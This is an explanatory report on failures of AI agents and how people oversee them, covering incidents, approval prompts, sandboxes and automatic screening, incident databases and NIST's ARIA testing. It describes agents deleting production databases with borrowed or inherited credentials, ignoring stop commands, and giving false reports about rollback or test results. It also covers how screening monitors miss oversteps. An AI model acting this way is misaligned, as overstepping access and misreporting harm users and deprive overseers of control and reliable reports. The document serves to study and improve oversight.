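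This design makes a repeat of Lemkin's accident much less likely, but a user can still approve a harmful change. If someone renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when publishing, Replit treats the rename as a deletion and drops the column's data. Separation also means maintaining two databases, and test data may not reveal a problem that real records would cause.

### Kiro and Cursor: permissions that were too broad

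Permissions protect data only if they are limited to what the task requires. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, failed while an engineer was using the company's coding agent, Kiro. The Decoder, summarising a Financial Times report, described a 13-hour outage after the agent decided to delete and recreate a system. According to Wang and colleagues, Kiro was supposed to fix a bug, but it inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off required for production changes.

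Amazon disputes that AI caused the outage and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions attached to an account). The outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customers contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

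Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but an engineer sent to fix a bug might well hesitate before deleting a live system. Companies often give staff broad access because they trust them to use it sparingly, and an agent that inherits that access may not show the same restraint. Amazon now requires peer review for production access, which gives a second person a chance to prevent such damage.

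Limits on an agent's access don't help when a person acts on its bad advice. Fortune (2026) reported in March on outages at Amazon's retail site. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that an engineer in that incident had followed inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The most damaging of the three deletions happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car-rental businesses. Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in staging, a test version of the live system. When it ran into a problem with its login details, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

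The volume held the production database. The agent had used an access token, a kind of password for software, that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, without knowing it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to remove the recent backups too, because the hosting company, Railway, stored them in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

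The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars they had booked, but the rental businesses had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data, but Crane wrote before that happened. By his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both companies had reasons to blame someone else. Crane had complained that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice clear. He also says the backups only looked unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters.

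As at Replit, written rules did not prevent the deletion. Crane says that both Cursor's instructions and the project's own prohibited destructive actions unless the user asked for them. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

In all three cases, the agent had more access than its task needed. Security engineers recommend granting only the access a task requires, a principle called least privilege. Applying it takes work, because someone has to decide what each task requires and adjust the permissions when the task changes. An agent with too little access also keeps stopping, which tempts people to give it broader permissions.

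### Why frequent approval prompts lose their value

An approval prompt asks a person to permit an agent's next action, so that the person keeps control while the agent does the work. But people approve almost everything. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, at 93%. By August, the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

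A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people have stopped reading, because most prompts concern routine commands and approving a safe command is the right decision. But a long run of harmless prompts can cause the alert fatigue that Penda had to guard against in its clinics.

Reading approval requests also takes time. Suppose an agent asks for permission 500 times in a day and one request is dangerous. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take about 83 minutes. A developer who reads one in ten saves most of that time but has only a 10% chance of noticing the dangerous one. If the tool asked only about the 20 most consequential actions, the developer could read every request in under four minutes, but would see the dangerous one only if the tool had included it in the 20.

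Anthropic tested people's attention to approval prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study and did not know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

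An automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six commands that the check allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked by about half a percentage point.

However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a database was deleted. Someone looking after their own company's data would probably read more carefully, though the 97% approval rate suggests a limit to that extra care. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its automatic check, so independent replication would be valuable.

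Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Adding more prompts for safety may therefore lead users to turn them all off.

### Sandboxes and automatic screening

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can work without reaching anything outside it. If the agent can't reach the production database from the sandbox, nobody has to approve each command to protect it. However, Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring, and that work requiring the internet or the host computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox is better suited to an agent that writes and tests code than to one that repairs a live service.

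Automatic screening gives an agent more access but uses a second model to judge risky actions. In Claude Code, the agent can read files and edit those within the project without this check, because developers can review and reverse such edits. For most other actions, the screening model receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, which could make a bad action look justified. A quick check comes first, and only the actions it flags get a slower examination.

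In Anthropic's tests in March, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the slower examination reduced this to 0.4%, or about 40 of 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff. The two steps together missed 17% of a set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, or about nine of them. The quick check alone missed only 6.6%, so adding the slower examination reduced interruptions but made the system somewhat less safe.

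In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model correctly classified an action as destructive but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Another person can make the same mistake, but the user who gave the instruction knows what they meant.

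The 17% isn't directly comparable with the 11% of commands that the check missed in the later experiment, because those commands were plainly dangerous and real oversteps are often more ambiguous.

Anthropic also compared sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic screening. This is useful evidence from outside a test, but a model graded the harm, and users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

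When the check blocks an action, Claude Code looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* follows a similar rule. He uses automatic screening for all of his own coding but checks each action by hand when the work affects other teams.

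### Staged changes and undo

Staging lets a person review a group of changes before any of them takes effect. On Railway's dashboard, users can stage changes such as adding a service or removing a database, see a list of the differences, discard some and apply the rest. Reviewers make one decision after seeing the combined effect of the changes, instead of being interrupted to approve each one.

People seem to engage more with larger proposals. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Some of the rejected plans were surely matters of taste, so the difference doesn't prove that people would spot a dangerous step in a plan. Staging also delays the work, and a reviewer faced with 200 changes may approve them as casually as a single permission request. Staging gave no protection at PocketOS because Railway staged changes made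 on its dashboard, while the agent used the programming interface, which carried out deletions immediately.

The dashboard also gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. A week after the PocketOS accident, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that users now had the same 48 hours to undo deletions made through the programming interface. If the agent made the same mistake today, PocketOS would probably lose a few minutes of service rather than a weekend.

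Delayed deletion works only if someone notices in time. Crane noticed the loss at PocketOS quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Staff who left at 4 p.m. on Friday and returned at 9 a.m. on Monday could discover a deletion up to 65 hours later, after Railway's 48 hours had run out. Replit allows seven days to recover a removed production database.

Undo has other drawbacks. Replit charges for the storage that production databases use. In *Soft Deletion Probably Isn't Worth It*, Willison relays software engineer Brandur's argument that marking records as deleted, instead of removing them, adds complexity and risk to other database queries. Brandur prefers to move deleted records to a separate table, where a company can recover them by hand and later clear them out. Keeping deleted data may also break a promise to a customer to erase it.

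Restoring an old version can erase newer work and data. Replit's automatic checkpoints include the code, the conversation with the agent and any connected databases, so restoring yesterday's checkpoint also reverses today's good work. A shop that restores a midnight production backup after a deletion at noon loses the morning's orders unless it has another record of them. Some actions can't be undone, such as an email that an agent has already sent to every customer.

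### What novices found difficult

Lemkin and Crane were experienced with software. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) studied how people who had never used agents coped with them. They reviewed 102 products marketed as AI agents and sorted the advertised uses into three groups: operating other software, creating things such as slides, and research or advice. They then asked 31 such people, most of whom often used chatbots and similar tools, to try tasks of these kinds.

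Each participant spent an hour on a video call and attempted two of three tasks, with 20 minutes for each. The tasks were to plan a three-day holiday, including flights and accommodation, to make slides for a ten-minute talk they would be willing to give, and to decide how best to spend $2,000 on their personal or professional development. Participants used Operator, from OpenAI, or Manus, a general-purpose agent, and thought aloud as they worked. Both agents could control a computer and let the user take over.

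Participants generally completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, and the agents impressed them. A benchmark that recorded only completed tasks would have given a favourable result. But Shome and colleagues identified five barriers:

- What the agents could do didn't match what users expected.
- The agents presumed users' trust without first establishing that they deserved it.
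- They did not adapt to the different ways people like to work with others.
- They produced an overwhelming amount of communication.
- They lacked the ability to assess their own knowledge and progress, which people rely on when they work together.

These barriers make oversight harder. A user who misunderstands what an agent can do may give it the wrong permissions, as PocketOS did with its token. A user who gets too many messages may miss an important one. An agent that can't recognise its own uncertainty may not ask for help when it should, such as before deleting a volume that it only assumes belongs to staging.

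The study didn't test how often novices would approve a harmful action. It also had no comparison group working without an agent, so it can't show whether the agents saved time or improved results. Participants used each agent only briefly. With practice, some of their difficulties may fade, but others, such as trusting an agent too readily, could get worse.

### When an agent's report is the only evidence

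People who don't watch an agent work have to rely on what it tells them afterwards. At Replit, the agent's false report about rollback could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because Lemkin might have stopped trying to recover the data. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. A recovery procedure that people can find and test without asking the agent is a better safeguard.

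An incomplete report can be as misleading as a false one, and harder to notice. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise twelve contracts, but one file is missing. If the agent delivers a polished summary of the other eleven without mentioning the missing file, the user has no reason to look for it.

An agent's false reports can also hide faults before anyone loses data. LatestLY reports that Replit's agent made up 4,000 users and gave false test results. A user who believed those results could have published an app that didn't work.

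The agent now has access to Replit's documentation, which should make its answers about recovery more accurate. But an agent with better information can still give an inaccurate report or leave out something the user has no other way of knowing, such as the missing contract.

Software can record an agent's commands and errors automatically, so the record doesn't depend on the agent's own account. In the contract example, such a log would include the agent's failure to open a file, but someone would still have to find that line. Manus already gave the novices a detailed log of its actions, and people who struggle with too much communication are unlikely to read one in full. Placing a short list of the log's failed steps and irreversible changes above the agent's summary would give them a better chance of noticing these problems.

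## What large collections of incidents and conversations show

The accidents at Replit and PocketOS became well known because the people who lost data wrote about them. Such cases show how a failure can happen, but not whether it is typical, which larger collections can help establish. Wang and colleagues classified 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, most of which had drawn no attention.

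### How Wang and colleagues chose the 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy) repository. They searched for records about agents using 98 product names, the collections' own "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" or "bot" in titles. This gave 979 records, or 950 without duplicates.

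They then checked each record against its source reports and excluded 255. Of these, 135 did not concern a real, deployed agent and 52 involved no actual failure. In the other 68, the failure arose outside the interaction with people, for example in a dispute over training data.

The search missed some relevant incidents. When the researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records excluded by the search, they found 23 that were relevant. At that rate, the search missed about 230 in all, so the 695 may be roughly three-quarters of the relevant incidents in the two collections. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the missed incidents probably affect the counts more than the list of failure types.

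The researchers defined "agent" broadly to include chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot as well as coding agents. They labelled an incident "low autonomy" if a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, as in a conversation with a chatbot, and "high autonomy" if the agent made decisions and acted on them itself while the person delegated, approved or watched. They labelled 453 incidents (65%) low autonomy and 242 (35%) high autonomy.

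### Twelve failure modes in three stages

Two of the researchers described what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped similar descriptions. After more than sixteen rounds of revision, the team had twelve failure modes in three stages. The table gives the number of incidents for each mode. One incident can involve several modes, so the numbers add up to more than 695.

| Stage | What went wrong (number of incidents) |
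|---|---|
| During the interaction | The agent went beyond what the user had asked for (261). The user could not tell where information came from (224), what the agent was or what role it had (88), or what it was doing (38). The user could not easily pause or limit it (81). |
| After an error | Nobody noticed before the error affected later actions or people (152). Someone noticed but had no time to act (60), could not regain control (42), or could not repair the harm (42). |
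| Over time | The agent's behaviour drifted from its role or the user's wishes (56). The user became dependent on it (54). Permission given for one purpose spread to others (44). |

The most common failure is going beyond the request, and it can be fairly harmless. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The first stage also includes Bing's two-hour conversation with a journalist and the private chats in Meta's Discover feed.

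In the second stage, people may recognise the problem and still be unable to stop it. An agent called OpenClaw kept deleting emails from a Meta employee's inbox despite her commands to stop. It had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and ended the program.

Failures in the third stage rarely show up in a single exchange. A Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks gradually gave in to customers who asked for discounts and free goods, until the business went broke.

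To check the categories, two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents, a fifth of the total. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the twelve modes and was 0.95 for autonomy. These scores are high, but the coders had helped to write the definitions, so outsiders might agree less often. Both coders also read the same news reports, so if a report was mistaken, they could agree and still be wrong.

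### What changes with autonomy

All twelve modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, but often in different forms. At low autonomy, unnoticed errors were usually in something a person could read. For example, the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report with invented references, which an academic spotted after publication. At high autonomy, the error could carry over into other systems. An agent from Lovable, a platform for building apps, wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones, and more than 170 apps went live with the flaw.

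High-autonomy failures could also affect people who had never used the agent. While exploring a gym's booking system for its user, one agent removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place. These failures were also harder to repair than false statements, because the agent had changed something. Google's Antigravity agent erased an entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

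Two failure modes each occurred mostly at one level of autonomy. Of the 60 incidents in which people had no time to intervene, 54 were at high autonomy. Of the 54 incidents that involved unhealthy dependence, 49 were at low autonomy, because someone can become attached to a chatbot that only talks.

These counts can't show that autonomy caused the differences. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones come mostly from later years, when agents were more capable and journalists may have covered them differently. The researchers also built their categories from mostly low-autonomy incidents, which they acknowledge may partly explain why they needed no separate category for high autonomy.

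The way incidents come to light can distort comparisons between more and less autonomous systems. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events. Among the 336 in which a generative AI system had acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those involving assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. But 76 of the 83 assistant records came from researchers who had demonstrated or reported a weakness, usually before it hurt anyone, while 33 of the 59 fully autonomous records were attacks or accidents in actual use. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted their full catalogue for how each event had come to light, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems, although some of the groups behind these figures were tiny.

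### Is the configuration to blame, or the model?

Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how an organisation deploys an agent, as well as on the model. The PocketOS accident supports this, since the company could have undone the deletion if the same model had made it on Railway's dashboard. Kiro's inherited access at Amazon also resulted from configuration.

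The claim is partly true by definition, since an undo button is part of the software around the model. But the model also affects what a user can stop. If Operator had asked before buying the eggs, the journalist could have said no, even with the same permissions. A model that reports its errors accurately also gives people more time to respond than one that hides them.

The researchers also make the stronger claim that the form a failure took depended less often on the model's competence than on the configuration. The incidents are weak evidence for this comparison. The researchers had already excluded failures that arose outside the interaction, so the remaining ones were bound to involve how people and agents worked together. The two collections also don't record how much autonomy an agent had, whether there was an approval step or whether anyone could undo the result.

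They also argue that lowering autonomy changes the form a failure takes, not whether it happens, but it may well do both. Finding the same failure mode at high and low autonomy shows only that it can occur at both, and it could still be much rarer at one. A direct test would give the same model the same task under different permissions and controls, as Wang and colleagues recommend, and count the failures under each.

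### Failures that draw no complaint

Potts and Sudhof took their data from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its users got free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details.

AI models read the transcripts and judged whether something had gone wrong. They counted a failure as visible if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the chatbot, complaining or repeating the request. A failure was invisible if the reply was wrong, off target or inadequate but the user gave no sign of a problem. A conversation could contain both kinds.

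By this method, 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations failed in some way, and 79% of the failures were invisible. An earlier version of the study, which used a larger sample from WildChat, counted only 18% of conversations as failures because it required clear evidence that the user had not achieved their goal. Of those failures, 78% were invisible, almost the same share. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on how strict the judge is, but the finding that most failures draw no reaction seems more robust.

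Many of the invisible failures look like successes. In what Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, the chatbot states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. In a silent mismatch, the chatbot gives a competent answer to a question the user didn't ask. The chatbot may also drift away from the original request, contradict itself without saying so, or repeat an answer the user has already tried to correct. In a walkaway, the user leaves without getting what they came for. Some failures fit none of these patterns.

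In the earlier version, failures were especially visible in software development. Programmers often find out quickly that code doesn't work, and many know enough to say what is wrong. Someone who asks for a historical date or a contract summary may have no such way to detect an error.

The 79% figure probably overstates how often people are fooled. In the earlier sample, almost two-thirds of conversations were a single message and a reply, so the user wrote nothing after seeing the answer. In conversations with several messages, about half of the failures were invisible. Even then, a user who says nothing may have noticed the error and looked up the answer elsewhere.

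The judgements are uncertain too. When the AI annotators saw only the transcript, their agreement was moderate on whether and how a conversation had failed (a kappa of 0.62), but barely better than chance on walkaways (0.16). When a transcript stops, the user may have given up or may have got what they needed.

Newer models failed less often in a comparison that Potts and Sudhof added later. Failure rates ranged from 41.7% down to less than 10%, but most of the failures were still invisible. If a model fails in 10% of conversations and only half of those failures are invisible, a company that watches only for complaints would still miss failures in 5 of every 100 conversations.

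In the earlier version, an AI model reviewed 1,038 failed conversations and judged that 94% of the failures would probably persist with a more capable chatbot. Given the improvement, that estimate was too pessimistic unless the newer conversations were much easier. The same review found that in about four-fifths of the failures, the chatbot answered instead of asking about something unclear or missing. The Oxford trial found a similar problem in conversations about medical symptoms. Developers can train a model to ask more questions.

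### The opposite biases of incident databases and chat logs

An incident enters a database only if someone notices the harm, connects it with AI and makes it public, and a contributor or search program then picks up the report. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a series of filters. If each of five filters passed half of the cases that reached it, about 3% of all cases would enter the database (0.5^5).

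Dramatic incidents are more likely to be recorded. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes how the AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on English-language media, which tend to report surprising or controversial events. The database is therefore likely to include a fatal car crash, but will probably miss a credit-scoring program that quietly disadvantages some districts in a country with little English-language press.

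Gradual harm is also easy to miss. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that both collections used by Wang and colleagues define an incident as a single event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence rarely produces an event anyone can report. None of its records contained a child's own account. Emotional dependence may therefore be much more common than the 54 cases among the 695 incidents suggest.

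Chat logs have almost the opposite bias. They include dull conversations and mistakes too small for a journalist to write about, but they usually end before any consequences. A log may contain a wrong dose without showing whether the user took it. WildChat's users also knew that researchers might publish their conversations, so they may have avoided the private subjects that people discussed on Meta's app.

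A log can also lack the information needed to recognise a failure. The Oxford researchers could tell when a participant had left out a symptom because they had the written scenario. Someone who had only the conversation might have judged the chatbot's advice reasonable.

Despite these gaps, incident databases are useful for finding dangers that existing tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark for AI agents. All 1,054 of its test cases involve an attacker who plants instructions for the agent to find. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, and 87 of them did real harm. Conversation logs are better for finding common problems that users don't report, such as errors that the AI states confidently.

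### Why neither gives the rate of harm per use

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = number of uses × harm per use × chance that a harm is recorded

Suppose one tool has 10 million uses and causes 1,000 harms, 5% of which are recorded in an incident database. Another has 100,000 uses and causes 100 harms, 10% of which are recorded. The database will show 50 incidents for the first tool and 10 for the second. Yet the second tool causes harm ten times as often per use, once in 1,000 uses compared with once in 10,000.

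Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents to the AI Incident Database, but individual cases attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The number of recorded incidents can therefore rise or fall even if AI systems have not become more or less dangerous.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these effects for US conversations in which people sought support about suicide or self-harm. They wanted to know how often chatbots encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but three of the 12 were safety tests and three were general reports about many users.

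The researchers then used figures from OpenAI and estimates of chatbot use to work out the totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful responses as a share of conversations | 60% | 33% |

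On these estimates, the total number of harmful responses rose while the rate per conversation fell by almost half. The directions of these changes are more believable than the percentages. The researchers applied OpenAI's results from deliberately challenging conversations to all such conversations, and assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. Both assumptions could be badly wrong. Their model gave only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

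Incident rates are easier to estimate when someone records use independently of the incidents. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses the autonomous miles that companies report to California's vehicle regulator. No comparable public record exists for most chatbots and coding agents.

Chat logs provide a count of uses, but only for the sampled conversations. They don't show how often a failure leads to harm, because they end when the user stops typing. If 10% of conversations fail and one failure in 100 hurts someone, the rate of harm is one in 1,000 conversations. If only one failure in 100,000 hurts someone, the rate is one in a million. Incident databases can't provide the share of failures that cause harm either, because they leave out most of the failures that did no harm. Penda phoned its patients afterwards to find out how they were.

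## Testing with ordinary users before and after release

Incident databases and chat logs record failures that have already reached the public. Developers can find some failures earlier by watching ordinary people use the system. Since May 2024, NIST has been working out how to do this through Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme to study what happens "when people use AI under controlled real-world conditions".

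### ARIA's three levels of testing

ARIA tests each application at three levels. In model testing, an engineer typically runs a fixed list of prompts to see whether the application does what its developer says it does. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an everyday purpose and then fill in a questionnaire. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal effects nobody knew about in advance.

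*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. These were chatbots for three tasks: describing a TV series without spoilers, planning a meal around someone's dietary needs, and planning a trip. According to the full report (NIST, 2025), each harmless task stood in for a more serious risk. Spoilers represented private or dangerous information, unsuitable recipes represented harmful bias in personalised answers, and invented landmarks represented confident falsehoods. This let people provoke failures safely, but a chatbot that withholds spoilers may not protect medical records equally well.

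The meal task shows how much the levels differ. For model testing, NIST wrote eight prompts, nearly all about making hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a nut allergy, a vegetarian guest or a $50 budget. Red teamers tried to get recipes containing forbidden ingredients. Field testers used their own diets and preferences, chose their own words, and continued until they felt they had the information they needed.

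NIST counted both releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content as violations, so a chatbot couldn't pass by refusing to answer.

### How the pilot scored the applications

Trained annotators read the conversations and answered set questions, such as whether the information was out of date. Red teamers and field testers reported their own impressions. NIST combined the two kinds of evidence and converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk.

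*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a measurement tree. Individual answers are at the bottom, and each level above summarises the one below, so a reader can trace an overall score back to the answers behind it. The field testing score is the average of the annotators' and testers' scores. The overall score is the highest of the three levels.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall risk |
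|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B: TV series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C: meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Taking the highest score prevents a good result at one level from hiding a bad one at another. If NIST had averaged the three levels, application C's score would have fallen from 6.30 to 4.16. However, one small sample can determine the overall score, as it did for C, whose score came entirely from model testing. The scores don't yet include a measure of uncertainty, and each application did a different task, so Greenberg and colleagues warn against using them to rank models.

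Application B did fairly well in model testing but worse with field testers. The testers typically gave it the best possible score for avoiding spoilers and middling scores for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. It may have avoided spoilers by saying too little. However, annotators reading the field conversations recorded violations, which could be withheld information or spoilers the testers hadn't recognised.

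Application C had the opposite result, scoring much worse in model testing than in the field. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may have struggled with isolated scripted prompts, or the prompts may not have resembled real meal planning. The detailed scores suggest that users' oversights explain at most part of the difference. Annotators answered five of the same questions at both levels, and on four of them they too gave the field conversations much lower (better) scores. For basic functionality, they gave 1.88 in the field and 9.00 in model testing. Only out-of-date information was worse in the field.

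Even expert annotators could not always decide whether a chatbot had broken a rule. In the judgements that NIST labels "non-calibrated", they reached this question 741 times and could not decide 111 times (15%). A further 267 calibrated judgements contained no undecided cases, and 18% of them found a violation.

### What the pilot could and could not find

Greenberg and colleagues report that testers and annotators were generally more favourable than unfavourable. The recurring problems were unnatural dialogue, unnecessary information and broken rules.

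The pilot was small for a study of ordinary use. According to *NIST Invites AI Developers to Submit Models for Risk Assessment Testing* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2024), NIST planned field tests with hundreds or thousands of people when it launched ARIA. Greenberg and colleagues' results came from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. If a problem affects 5% of users, there is about a 38% chance (0.95^19) that it will affect none of 19 field testers.

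The questionnaire asked field testers whether the information was accurate and easy to understand, and how likely they were to prepare the meal, but it didn't check what they had understood or what they did afterwards. Someone newly diagnosed with coeliac disease may not know that soy sauce usually contains wheat, so they could rate an unsafe recipe as accurate, clear and satisfying.

NIST plans to match the annotators' questions more closely to the testers', give some answers more weight than others, and calculate the uncertainty in the scores. In September 2026, it published its *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* for organisations that want to run similar evaluations. ARIA doesn't certify products, so taking part doesn't prove that an application is safe.

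### Checking what users understand

ARIA's field testers used a chatbot for a task, but they weren't also doing a job at the same time. In the Playbook's *Map*, NIST goes further towards real conditions by advising organisations to study the time frame, physical surroundings and social environment in the intended setting or one very close to it. It also advises them to consider whether something other than AI would work better.

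For the hospital summary program described at the start, this would mean testing on the ward's own computers, with records as incomplete as they usually are and doctors who have other patients waiting. Specialists could check every summary before anyone acted on it.

NIST also recommends checking whether users correctly understand a system's output. Asking doctors whether a summary was clear measures their impression of it. To measure their understanding, a researcher could take the summary away and ask what the patient's current dose is, what information was missing, and what the doctor would do next. The researcher could then compare the answers with the full record.

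Some of the test summaries should contain errors, because a doctor who trusts every summary will do well if they are all correct. If 4 of 20 are wrong, a doctor who accepts them all still makes the right decision 16 times. The researcher should therefore report separately how many wrong summaries doctors caught and how many correct ones they rejected.

In *Measure*, NIST recommends testing prototypes with end users early and throughout development, then comparing the system's performance before and after release. Test participants should also resemble the people who will use the system. Doctors who volunteer to test AI, for example, may be more patient with it than their colleagues are.

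### What other kinds of test detect, cost and miss

Developers can choose from several other methods, which find different problems and vary widely in cost.

| Method | Good at detecting | Main cost | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability test | Misleading labels, confusing output, steps people skip | A few sessions and someone to observe them | Rare errors and slow changes in trust |
| Randomised user trial | Whether people do better with the system than without it | Many participants, and months of work | Rare harm and effects after the trial ends |
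| Staged release | Faults that appear only with real users and heavy demand | Delay, and the ability to reverse the release | Harm that the first users don't notice or report |
| Monitoring after release | Rare failures, drift and unexpected uses | Staff, records and protection of users' privacy | Consequences outside the product |

Usability tests are usually the cheapest place to start, because common problems show up with only a few participants. If 30% of people misread a button, a test with five participants has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of including at least one who does. An observer can also ask participants why they did something.

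A randomised trial can show whether a system improves results, but detecting modest improvements takes many participants. In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, about 43% of participants chose the right service. A trial would need about 1,600 responses per group for a good chance of detecting a rise to 48%, and the Oxford trial had 600. Simulated users could save money, but in the Oxford comparison their behaviour did not predict where real people would go wrong.

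Staged release limits how many people a fault can reach. Suppose a service has a million uses a day and harms someone once in 10,000 uses. A full release would harm about 700 people in its first week, while a release to 1% of users would harm about seven. But the company still has to notice those seven cases among 70,000 uses. An A/B test can compare the new version with the old one during this stage. However, OpenAI's A/B test showed that such a test may measure only what users like.

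Monitoring has to continue after the release is complete to catch drift. *Measure* recommends collecting feedback from the people affected by a system as well as those using it, and recording how long the organisation takes to respond to and repair faults. For the hospital program, that would mean asking patients and pharmacists about mistakes too, because they may notice a false summary before the doctor who relied on it does.

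### Are realistic tests worth the time and risk?

Developers can reasonably object that such tests are slow, expose people to risk, and go out of date when the model changes. The Oxford researchers collected their data in 2024, and by the time Nature Medicine published their trial in 2026, companies had replaced the models it tested. Delaying a system that works can also harm people. In Tanzania, people screened for eye disease with AI support were about twice as likely to reach a specialist, so a long delay would have made some patients wait longer for an appointment.

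Some problems found in user tests, such as a clinic's slow internet connection or a misleading sharing button, will remain after a company replaces the model. If the company changes only the button, it can retest the button without repeating a trial of the model's answers. If it changes the model, it should test the answers again and watch a small group of people use them, because a new tone can affect how much they trust the advice.

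Automatic scoring can make it cheaper to test the answers repeatedly. In a Singapore pilot of tests for generative AI applications, the AI Verify Foundation (2025) found that AI judges were necessary but needed careful design and calibration by people. The participants also considered human experts critical at every stage. For example, an automatic judge could score a thousand new summaries overnight, while a doctor reads a sample to check that the scores still make sense.

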